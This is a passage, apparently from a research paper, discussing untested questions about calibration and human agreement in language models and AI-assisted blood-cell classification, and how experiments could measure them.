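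No one has tested whether language models show the trade-off between calibration and agreement found in the blood-cell networks. Instruction tuning worsened both properties, but that doesn't show how recalibrating a model that already matches people would affect its agreement with them. A direct test would measure such a model's distance from annotators before and after recalibrating it against known answers. Some of the tasks would need an outcome that doesn't depend on opinion, unlike the emotion and preference labels that Ni and colleagues used.

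It is also unclear whether a cautious language model would make its users better calibrated, as the cautious blood-cell display did. Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the model's answers, not in answers they later gave on their own. A further difficulty is that the human-alignment theory assumes users form their confidence before the AI gives its own. A persuasive explanation may change how a doctor sees the case, so an experiment would need to record the doctor's confidence before showing any text.
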